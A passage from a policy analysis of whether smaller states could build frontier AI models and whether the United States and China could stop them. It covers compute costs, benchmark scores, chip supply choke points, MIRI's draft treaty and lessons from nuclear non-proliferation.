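A developer with half as many could do the same work in 200 days. The Malaysian site has about four times as many, so a single user could finish in 25 days if they had the whole site and ran nothing else on it.

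Mistral had far fewer chips. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwells, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Merien, 2026). By Epoch's conversions, each is equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, so Mistral had about 9,500 H100-equivalents, a fifteenth of the number in the example. The 2025 run would take more than four years on that cluster.

The 2025 figure is also out of date as a measure of the frontier. By the end of November 2026, the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. In principle, it could repeat the 2025 run in ten days. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that operators often split a site among many jobs, so a site's size is not a measure of the training runs done there. It does show how much computing power the leaders could put into a single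 run.

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, if a smaller state took two years to build a copy of Colossus 2, the record would be about eleven times higher by the time it finished. The trend may well slow down. Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site Epoch tracks, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, less than double what Colossus 2 already draws, although newer chips will do more work with each megawatt.

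### The strongest models from smaller states

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an "Intelligence Index". Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* and Xataka's *Mistral da su mayor salto hasta ahora* give the following scores on the version current in October 2026.

| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
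| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | United States | 53 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | China | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | France | 38 |

Mistral has improved quickly. Its previous large model scores 9 on the same index. But a one-point gain on the index doesn't always represent the same gain in capability, and two models are too few to predict the next one's score.

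Large 4 does best in cybersecurity. It scored 82 percent on a test of reproducing and patching software vulnerabilities, which Mistral calls the highest result of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about zero on that test, but Tom's Hardware notes that both declined some of the tasks, so their scores partly reflect safeguards. On another test in the same group, Large 4 scored 16 percent, compared with 37 percent for Astra. Still, a model that lags well behind overall can be strong in a field where misuse is a worry.

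Artificial Analysis ranks Large 4 first among models from outside the United States and China, so the best models it has tested from South Korea, the UAE, Canada, Japan and India must score lower. These include models from well-funded developers such as South Korea's LG and Canada's Cohere.

Some national models are also built on models trained in other countries. K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi released with G42 in 2025, is a retrained version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5. In the same year, the Indian company Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a small Mistral model. Such projects give engineers useful experience, but they don't show that a country could produce the underlying model if open weights were no longer available. The UAE has also trained models from scratch. Its Technology Innovation Institute made Falcon 180B in 2023 using about 4,000 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon.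 Mistral used its own data centres for Large 4, but the chips in them were still American designs.

The United States and China now account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models, according to Dror Poleg, who charts it. Small national projects may be missing because the database excludes models whose training compute nobody can estimate, but they would hardly change the total.

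### Money, power, people and chips

A rich country could afford to repeat the 2025 run. Epoch puts the capital cost of the Malaysian site at $17.9 billion, or about $31,000 for each H100-equivalent. At that price, 145,000 of them would cost around $4.4 billion, and renting them for 100 days would cost much less. A site the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $45 billion. South Korea, Germany or the UAE could spend that much on something it considered vital, but it would have to keep spending to keep up, since the leaders are still building. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year.

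Electricity is a tighter limit for some countries and an advantage for others. At the Malaysian site's ratio of chips to power, 145,000 H100-equivalents need under 120 megawatts, which most industrial countries could supply. A gigawatt is much harder to supply. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) calculates that Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, at full load, would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres use now, and that the full campus would use a quarter as much as the whole country. The UAE can probably manage the first gigawatt because state-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, while American developers may wait years for a grid connection.

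Even so, progress is slower than the announcements suggest. In August 2026 the builders had enclosed two 100-megawatt halls and expected to hand them over within the year, according to *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In late October The National reported that it was unclear how far the work had got and that everything beyond the first phase was still only planned. War has also made the project harder. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Reuters reported in September that the Emiratis were redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. That would make the chips harder to destroy, but large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

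Talent is harder to measure. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, relays a count by The Economist in which the United States and China lead in top AI researchers. The count draws on papers at NeurIPS, a large academic conference, but frontier companies publish little of what they know about training. The index scores may be better evidence. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scores 42, four points more than Mistral's Large 4, with less than a third as many total weights. Z.ai evidently gets more from a model of a given size, and Mistral could not close that gap just by buying chips.

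A determined government can accumulate money, power stations and even researchers over time, but its access to chips depends on foreigners. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly to American designs, and the United States can require a licence to export them. Taiwan itself does not build frontier models, despite making the chips. China is the obvious alternative supplier, but it doesn't have many chips to spare. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Every ambitious plan outside the two great powers therefore depends on the United States continuing to sell chips.

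### Whether middle powers should try

This dependence is the main argument for not competing. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) observes that middle powers don't control compute, model weights or access to the most advanced systems, so everything they do with AI depends on the foreign and trade policies of the great powers. It recommends that they look for a niche instead. A country might use AI in industries where it is already strong, or supply data, raw materials or a part of the hardware chain that others need. If AI turns out to resemble oil, a country with a good source of income can buy what it needs without producing any. Building a national model that trails China's open-weight models may be a poor use of the same money, since the country's companies could download a better one for free.

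The commentary is less reassuring about a world in which the great powers treat AI as a military asset and reserve their best systems for a few trusted partners. A middle power would then have to choose a patron and make itself indispensable. If it chose badly or had nothing to offer, it would be left with old models. That risk is also the best argument for keeping the ability to build models, because a government that had never trained a large one would lack the staff and data centres to start as soon as its supplier cut it off.

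Keeping that option open does not require matching the leaders. Merien's case for Large 4 is mostly about control. European banks and government agencies can run the model on their own machines, keep their data in the EU, and use it for security work that American models refuse to do. But the model must still be good enough that people choose it over a Chinese one, and on present index scores that is doubtful for most purposes.

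The UAE is pursuing both strategies, mostly by buying. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) describes agreements under which OpenAI will extend its work with the emirate's government, energy companies and state investors. Funds in the region are also discussing taking a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE gets early use of a frontier model and perhaps some influence over the company that makes it, but it would not gain the ability to build one itself.

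### Alone or together

No smaller state is likely to reach the frontier alone within the next three years, but several could repeat the 2025 run. The two halls in Abu Dhabi would hold roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than the run requires, if the builders fill them as densely as the Malaysian site. By then the leading developers would be using many times as much computing power and would have several more years of experience. An unexpected discovery or wartime levels of government spending on AI could upset this forecast, but neither would remove the need for imported chips.

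A European project would have better odds than France alone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which adds up known and announced AI data centres, projects about 2 gigawatts in Europe by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. The whole continent therefore has less than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 today, spread over many sites and owners. The 2031 figure would be enough for serious competition, but it assumes that developers complete most of what they have announced. A South Korean project suggests that this assumption is optimistic. In 2025 Epoch's database included a 3-gigawatt cluster there, planned for 2028 and rated "likely". If construction had started, the cluster should now be the largest project on Epoch's list of planned sites, but the largest one listed is Microsoft's, which suggests that construction has not begun.

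Members of a joint project would find it easier to share the cost than to agree on one or two very large sites, though each would prefer its own, and to put their best researchers in one organisation. One candidate is the 1-gigawatt campus that France and the UAE have announced in France, with up to 500,000 advanced chips by 2028 and Mistral as a user. Epoch roughly estimates its capacity at 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than Colossus 2 has now. If everything went to plan, a European developer would have about as much computing power in 2028 as the leading American one had in 2026. A larger coalition that included South Korea, Japan or the Gulf states might do somewhat better by 2030, if Washington approved the chip sales.

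All of this assumes that the frontier keeps moving. If the United States and China halted their own frontier development, as the self-restraint version requires, a copy of Colossus 2 would still cost about $45 billion, but it would no longer be obsolete when it opened. A rich smaller state or a European consortium might then catch up in a few years. Smaller states would therefore matter much more as possible builders under a joint halt than they do while the great powers are racing.

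Smaller states are also much closer to the limits in MIRI's draft agreement than to the frontier. The draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the six-times rule (six FLOP per weight per token), its training took nearly four times that limit. Mistral's 3,800 chips could reach the limit in about three days.

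## Could the United States and China stop smaller states from building them?

The United States and China could probably stop smaller states from building advanced AI for several years if they stopped building frontier models themselves and the smaller states that supply the chip industry helped them. If they kept building, they could hold most countries behind the frontier, but they would have much more trouble keeping those countries from getting models as good as their own from a year or two earlier.

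The most detailed plan for stopping everyone is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The plan's rules for outsiders are meant to lengthen that period.

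### What the plan requires

The halt applies first to its own members, including the United States and China. They may not train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or put more than 10²³ FLOP into further training of an existing one. The limit on further training is lower because people have already downloaded many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and no treaty can recall those copies. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead only if an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, approve it in writing. A Canadian university with a mid-sized project would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China.

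Members then have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on their territory and bring it into a declared data centre. MIRI's researchers chose 16 to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a forbidden run on a cluster small enough to escape the rule would be impractically slow. Inspectors at the declared sites would check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the jobs the operator had reported.

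Countries that stay outside get almost no chips. Inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and members normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Both great powers must approve even sales of chip-making machines between members, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. The draft also requires permission to sell outsiders any chip made with 28-nanometre technology, which the industry introduced around 2011, or anything finer. Phones and laptops depend on such chips, so the great powers could use this rule to damage an outsider's whole economy.

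Members may not help anyone with prohibited research, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The rule would cover a company that hired an engineer in another country to operate chips in a third.

If the United States and China both suspect a hidden project in a member state, they can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. States outside the coalition have no such duty, so the coalition would rely on satellites, intercepted messages and informers to monitor them. It would normally respond to a project it considered dangerous with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those failed, members could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre.

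The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes inducements in its post on countries that refuse to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The team expects these offers to work on most countries that have many advanced chips, since nearly all of them depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

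### The other countries in the supply chain

The plan depends on a few choke points, steps in making a chip that only one or a few firms can perform. A firm designs the processor, and a factory prints it onto silicon with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The manufacturer then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The draft and the team's post identify the following firms.

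| Step | Main firms | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Mostly Nvidia | United States |
| Making the processor | TSMC, with about 90 percent of the most advanced production | Taiwan |
| Building extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea (the first two) and United States |

Japan also belongs on the list, because its companies lead the market for the light-sensitive chemicals used to print chips, and they build several of the other machines in a modern plant. The United States has another choke point in chip design software, where the American companies Synopsys and Cadence compete with Siemens of Germany.

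An outsider would need all of these steps to make its own advanced chips, so losing any one would stop it or set it back by years. China has been trying to reproduce them with far more money and engineers than any smaller state could find, and the team describes China's progress as slow. It is therefore very unlikely that a country such as India or the UAE could build its own complete chip industry within a decade.

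Keeping finished chips from an outsider is harder, because the outsider needs only one willing seller. This is the main reason China's help matters. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but even one percent of the world's stock of AI compute would be about 171,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough to repeat the 2025 training run in the earlier example. If China were left outside the coalition, it could equip a friendly government.

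The great powers would also need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Washington has a good record of getting it. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and the company makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego, where American law applies to them. But under a joint plan, the great powers would be asking these countries to give up both sales and building frontier models. South Korea would be the most awkward partner, since it makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory and has companies with ambitions in AI. Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because Beijing does not accept it as a state that can sign treaties. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT either, but it admits IAEA inspectors through an agreement with the agency and the United States, and MIRI's researchers suggest copying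 that arrangement.

### How long denial would last

Even a perfect embargo would lose its effect over time, because the compute needed to build an equally good model keeps falling. The speed of this decline matters more to the plan than almost anything else.

Take a country that has 10,000 H100-equivalents and cannot get more. That is about what Mistral used for Large 4, and MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of that size. The example run from 2025 needed 145,000 of them for 100 days. If the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years until 10,000 are enough is

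t = ln(145,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a three-fold fall each year, this is 2.67 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.4 years. The table gives the result for faster rates and for smaller clusters, including the 16 chips that the draft would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
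| 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1 year | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |

These periods start in 2025, so the shortest have already run out. The country could also train for 300 days instead of 100. It would then need a third as many chips, which would shorten the wait by a year at the slowest rate. But the table is about matching a model from 2025. To match a model that took ten times as much compute, a country with 10,000 chips would have to wait as long as the table gives for 1,000 chips.

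#### Estimates of the rate

The three-fold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, who studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the rate with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. Other researchers have found similar rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to four-fold a year.

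More recent work mostly points to a faster fall. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They found efficiency gains that were faster than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly fall at several-fold and possibly ten-fold or more. It also warns that the estimates depend on doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them could change a result by almost a factor of ten. The six-fold row in the table is a round number from this range.

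The two fastest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. For each of several capability levels, the post measures how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average across levels is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. Results for single levels range from two-fold to almost 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to a few unusual models. The post's forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two-fold and 200-fold.

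One critic replied in the comments that newer models do better partly because their developers tune them to the tests. He added that many of them do more computing when they answer a question, so comparing only training compute makes them look more efficient than they are. But his own forecast for one capability level implied that the training compute needed would fall about 13-fold in a year. He and the post's author agreed that three-fold was too low for developers who are catching up. A yearly fall of between three- and 16-fold seems the most reasonable assumption. At that rate, a country with 10,000 chips would have a 2025-level model between one and two and a half years after the original.

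#### Why an isolated country would be slower

MIRI's team is much more optimistic about denial than these figures suggest. It accepts that better methods could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but writes that this "would take many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state". MIRI published the 60-fold estimate within weeks of a plan that seems to depend on a much lower one.

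The two claims are compatible because the estimates describe countries and companies that were catching up with a leader. When a leading developer releases a new model, others learn that such a model is possible, read what researchers publish about it, and train their own models on its answers, which makes the second model cheaper to build than the first. An isolated country with nobody building ahead of it would have to make the discoveries itself.

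It would also have to make these discoveries with few chips, and many discoveries need a lot of chips. By the estimate Scher cites, about half of recent innovations needed only a handful, but those may be the less important half. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments on how much compute each innovation saves in training runs of different sizes. Most of the innovations tested saved about the same proportion at every size, but together they accounted for less than a tenth of the total gain. Most of the gain came from innovations that save proportionally more in larger runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which cuts the compute needed in large runs by a factor of 10 to 50. Some other innovations do little in small runs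 or even make results worse, so a researcher with a few dozen chips might test one and reject it.

A halt would also reduce the number of people doing this research. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at a tenth of the effort the 2.4 years in the table would become 24, and the one year at the 16-fold rate would become about ten. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because the people who carried on might be unusually able and would still have the best ideas left to try. AI systems may also soon do much of the research themselves. Scher points out that they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, so a country that kept a few thousand chips running might have more researchers than would be expected from its population.

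"Many years" is therefore a fair description of what an isolated country would face under a halt, although nobody can say how many. While the United States and China keep racing, smaller states are not isolated from their work. They can read the two countries' papers, hire their former staff and learn from their products, so the periods in the table apply to them with little change.

### Chips that are already out there

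An embargo on new chips would not affect the roughly three million H100-equivalents already outside the United States and China, about twenty times as many as the 2025 run used. The MIRI team therefore calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join the coalition, where inspectors could monitor those chips.

If a country with many chips refused, its stock would shrink as chips broke down and went out of date, as the team expects, but this would not help much unless research had also stopped. If half of the chips failed within three years while the compute needed for a given model fell three-fold each year, the remaining half could do what about 13 times the original stock could have done at the start. The draft mentions a better long-term answer, in which new chips would stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. Engineers would need perhaps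 two to five years to make these locks secure, and the chips already in use do not have them.

#### Smuggling

Smugglers have evaded chip controls on a large scale. MIRI's researchers estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had entered China illegally when they wrote the draft, and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 is within that range. Both estimates are uncertain, but even the lowest figure is ten times the size of Mistral's cluster. A smaller state that obtained a tenth as many chips as Epoch estimates for China could repeat the 2025 run in about seven months.

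A smaller state would find it harder to smuggle chips than China did. Chinese companies could pay high prices, and their government had no reason to stop them. American officials mostly tried to control the sale and then lost track of the chips. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip to its destination, police would pose as buyers and sellers to catch dealers, and China would help enforce the rules. These measures would surely reduce smuggling, but we can only guess by how much, because no government has tried them. Most of the smuggling figures also come from a time when buyers were purchasing millions of chips a year. If the great powers kept building, sales would stay that high, and a few percent of those chips could equip a national project. Under a halt, the coalition could limit production to replacements, and missing chips would be easier to notice.

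#### Renting chips abroad

Cloud rental is a significant loophole, since China gets about a quarter of its computing power that way, by the estimate cited earlier. The draft does not forbid outsiders to rent chips in member countries, and relies on inspectors to notice forbidden runs on those chips. The coalition could instead ban such rentals altogether.

Inspectors would have a much easier job during a halt. Chips must exchange data far faster to train a large model than to answer customers' questions, so operators could install slow cables that prevent training but still let the chips answer questions. If American and Chinese companies were still training their own models, their data centres would need fast cables. An inspector would then have to work out whether a large job belonged to a permitted company or to a customer hiding behind a shell company, and the data centre's owner would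 be reluctant to let a foreign official look closely at either.

### Hidden sites and travelling researchers

Larger secret projects are easier for agencies to find. A single H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need as much electricity as a small city. MIRI's researchers think a data centre of that size would be hard to hide, and one with 10,000 chips could probably be found. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100. An owner might put the chips in an old aluminium smelter, where heavy power use would attract no notice. The researchers suggest sending inspectors to such places, but inspectors could not enter those in countries outside the coalition.

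For now, a site small enough to hide has too little computing power to matter much. A developer with 1,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, by MIRI's calculation, but would need 40 years for the 2025 run. After three years of three-fold annual improvement, the same developer could match that run in about a year and a half. A detection system that works today could therefore fail within a few years if research continued.

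#### Training across many sites

A government could also divide the work among many small sites and connect them over the internet. This is possible but currently slow and awkward, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the six-times rule, that is 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/8,000 of the 2025 run.

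To stop this, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, work together on a task, or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second. It limits a cluster's combined memory as well as its computing speed, and it bans research into better methods of distributed training. A developer using 16-chip sites would need about 9,000 of them to match the 2025 run in 100 days, and somebody would probably notice or talk. With 1,000-chip sites, it would need only 145, which a large country might manage. The cluster definition binds only members, but the export controls should keep non-members from collecting that many chips.

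#### Emigrating researchers

Controlling people is less reliable than controlling chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that probably hundreds of them are essential to frontier work. They quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget. Such a small group is easy to watch, but a country that attracted ten of them would gain a great deal.

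Under the draft, a researcher who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest whenever he entered a member state. Governments would interview people with the relevant skills, track where they worked, and pay them to do safer research. Governments have used the last method before, when an international centre began funding peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists in 1994 so that they would not sell their skills to other countries.

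These rules make sense only as part of a halt. While Google and OpenAI are hiring engineers to build advanced AI, a government could hardly prosecute an engineer for doing the same work in Paris, unless it treated ordinary AI research as a state secret. American law allows something close to that, since sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But many researchers at American AI companies are foreign, so applying the rule strictly would harm those companies first.

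### Sabotage and the risk of war

If a government had the chips and the people and ignored sanctions, the great powers would have to either use force or accept its building advanced AI. The draft lists several precedents for force besides the 2025 air strikes on Iran. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. In 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges.

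Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but seven smaller states do: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The MIRI team presents North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a country that defies a treaty, because most governments imposed crippling sanctions on it. North Korea built the bomb anyway. The draft acknowledges more openly that the penalties were not enough.

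A nuclear-armed government could deter an attack on a data centre even if it were unwilling to start a nuclear war over one, as long as the attacker was unsure how it would respond. The draft has members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but this does not bind outsiders, and even members might break the promise once a missile has been fired. Cyberattacks are less provocative, though they may only delay a project, and the victim may respond in kind. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war as high in a scenario where countries restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They also observed that such threats work only if countries can see what the others are building, which will become harder if training needs fewer chips.

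Another danger is that intelligence agencies could wrongly conclude that a state has a secret AI project. Scher suggests that agencies could look for such projects with the methods they have used to search for hidden weapons programmes. His source on those methods is a 2004 British inquiry best known for finding that much of the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons was unreliable. AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a chemical or nuclear programme, so false alarms about AI are at least as likely.

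MIRI's researchers think that leaders who understood the danger would still take these risks, because a war might kill many people but a superintelligence might kill everyone. The argument is hard to answer for anyone who shares that belief. But a government that kept building despite sanctions would presumably not share it, and would see a foreign attack on a valuable national project. Its own population and most other countries would probably agree if the attackers were building the same thing at home.

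The great powers would seldom face this choice if denial worked. Britain, France and India depend on imported chips and on trade with the countries that would threaten them. Russia is a harder case because it has a very large nuclear arsenal and has already lost most of its trade with the West. It relies heavily on China, so Beijing's participation would matter more than anything Washington could do.

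### With a halt and without one

If the United States and China halted their own work, they could probably prevent any smaller state from training a frontier-sized model for five years, and perhaps ten. This rough estimate, based on the figures above, assumes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan cooperate, that countries with many chips let inspectors in, and that research slows sharply. Large training runs would be illegal everywhere, so any sign of one would be grounds for action. The weak points would be small research groups, which no known method can reliably find, and AI systems that can do research. MIRI's researchers, who wrote the plan for the technology of 2025, concede that progress in chips or methods before the halt would make it harder to enforce.

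Without a halt, the two powers could use the same choke points to keep smaller states away from the frontier. But the race is already so expensive and fast that no smaller state is likely to catch up in the next three years, even if it can buy chips freely. An embargo would mainly affect models one or two years behind the leaders, which are the ones it is worst at stopping. Continued research would keep lowering the number of chips needed to build them, and companies would keep offering products that others could copy. Some of those models might still be dangerous. For example, if the leaders build a model in 2027 that can help design a biological weapon, a country with 10,000 chips might be able to build its equivalent by 2029.

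The great powers could lengthen that delay without halting their own development if they kept their research secret, guarded their model weights and sold access only to customers they had checked. Chinese companies would have to stop releasing their models openly, and American ones would lose much of their foreign business. Secrecy would also make it harder for each government to see what the other was building while both were still racing.

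## Would the two great powers want to stop smaller states?

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb while each had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. Two great powers can therefore restrain other states without trusting each other or ending their own competition. But both must want to restrain them, and the superpowers did not want to at first.

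### How Washington and Moscow came to cooperate

In the 1950s both superpowers gave up nuclear secrecy and began sharing the technology with allies such as France and China, according to the Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), which summarises research by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller. Soon afterwards the superpowers jointly created the IAEA to apply safeguards to this sharing. They had not yet decided that their allies should go without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped China's bomb programme until the two governments fell out, and American officials seriously considered letting certain allies have the bomb.

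When there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said in *The President's News Conference* (1963) that he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. He was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so he had a reason to mention a frightening number. Kristensen and Korda count only nine nuclear-armed states today, although more than thirty countries have at some time looked into building a bomb.

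In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman credit the superpowers with much of the difference. They built a game-theoretic model of what each government would do given what it expected the others to do, and compared its predictions with data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the NPT or broke its rules. Scholars had usually explained the treaty either as a grand bargain, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for civil nuclear help and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel that forced its rules on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman combine the two explanations. In their account, most countries complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear states, as long as their neighbours complied too. The rest would have built bombs anyway, but there were few enough of them for the superpowers to coerce.

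In a discussion of Miller's work (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Coe explains why neither superpower could simply give its allies nuclear weapons. If the United States let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would do the same for its own. Neither would gain much on the other, and both would lose influence over allies who no longer needed their protection. Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with a bomb.

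An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows the problem. Suppose a superpower gains 3 points by arming an ally and its rival loses 3, but the superpower also loses 1 point of influence over the ally. If only one superpower arms an ally, it gains 2 points overall and its rival loses 3. If both do, each loses 1. Each superpower does better by arming its ally whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rivals can escape it if each can tell when the other breaks its word and can retaliate.

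Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers learned this from experience, as France became a difficult member of NATO and China turned against Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti is unconvinced. In *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews introduced by Thomas Maddux, Nuti argues that Soviet leaders worried mainly about West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said outright that the NPT was directed against West Germany. Nuti also gives more weight than they do to mutual vulnerability. While the United States was clearly ahead, its leaders preferred to strengthen NATO by sharing nuclear weapons with allies. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, American leaders had to stabilise relations with Moscow, and non-proliferation was partly a by-product of that effort.

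Nuti adds that both superpowers dropped non-proliferation when they had something more urgent to do. They cooperated on it for decades, but only where it suited both of them. Soviet officials did not criticise India's test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India could help balance China. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the American defence secretary said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

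### Why other countries complied

An understanding between the superpowers would have achieved little if everyone else had ignored it. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of American sanctions deterred many countries that depended on the United States for trade or military protection from starting a nuclear programme. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme that was already running. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so the sanctions that the United States actually imposed look like failures.

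Miller argues that a threat has to be believable as well as painful. He dates the success of American sanctions from the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that committed the government to punish countries seeking the bomb. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), he adds two cases in which the country depended too little on the United States. Pakistan did not rely heavily on the United States when American officials first threatened it, and it built the bomb. Two decades of American pressure failed to change Iran's plans, but sanctions by many countries led it to accept strict limits. Exporters were also tightening their controls on nuclear equipment from the mid-1970s, as the political scientist Julia Macdonald points out in the discussion by Saunders and colleagues, so it is hard to say how much the threats achieved by themselves.

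Washington also had to persuade countries to join the regime and accept its later rules. Rebecca Gibbons, who criticised the Manhattan Project comparison, describes this work in her book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw 2022) reports her finding that American officials began with low-effort methods, such as messages from embassies, and could move on to personal requests from the president, offers of nuclear assistance and threats to withhold aid. These methods worked best on countries with close ties to the American-led order. Japan was very sensitive to what Washington wanted, while Egypt still refuses the IAEA's stricter inspections. Cuba, well outside that order, joined the NPT only in 2002, apparently because it feared an American attack.

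Bell (2023) likewise attributes the success of American non-proliferation policy first to material power, including the country's position in the civil nuclear industry. The United States has a similar position in AI chips today. China could help the United States use that power against smaller states, as the Soviet Union did, or it could offer those states an alternative.

### What the great powers fear

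Washington and Beijing share one fear about the spread of AI. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, writes in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express) that neither wants tools for cyberattacks to reach malicious actors. That fear is about criminals and terrorists, and a German or Indian frontier model would not obviously add to it unless someone stole the model or published its weights.

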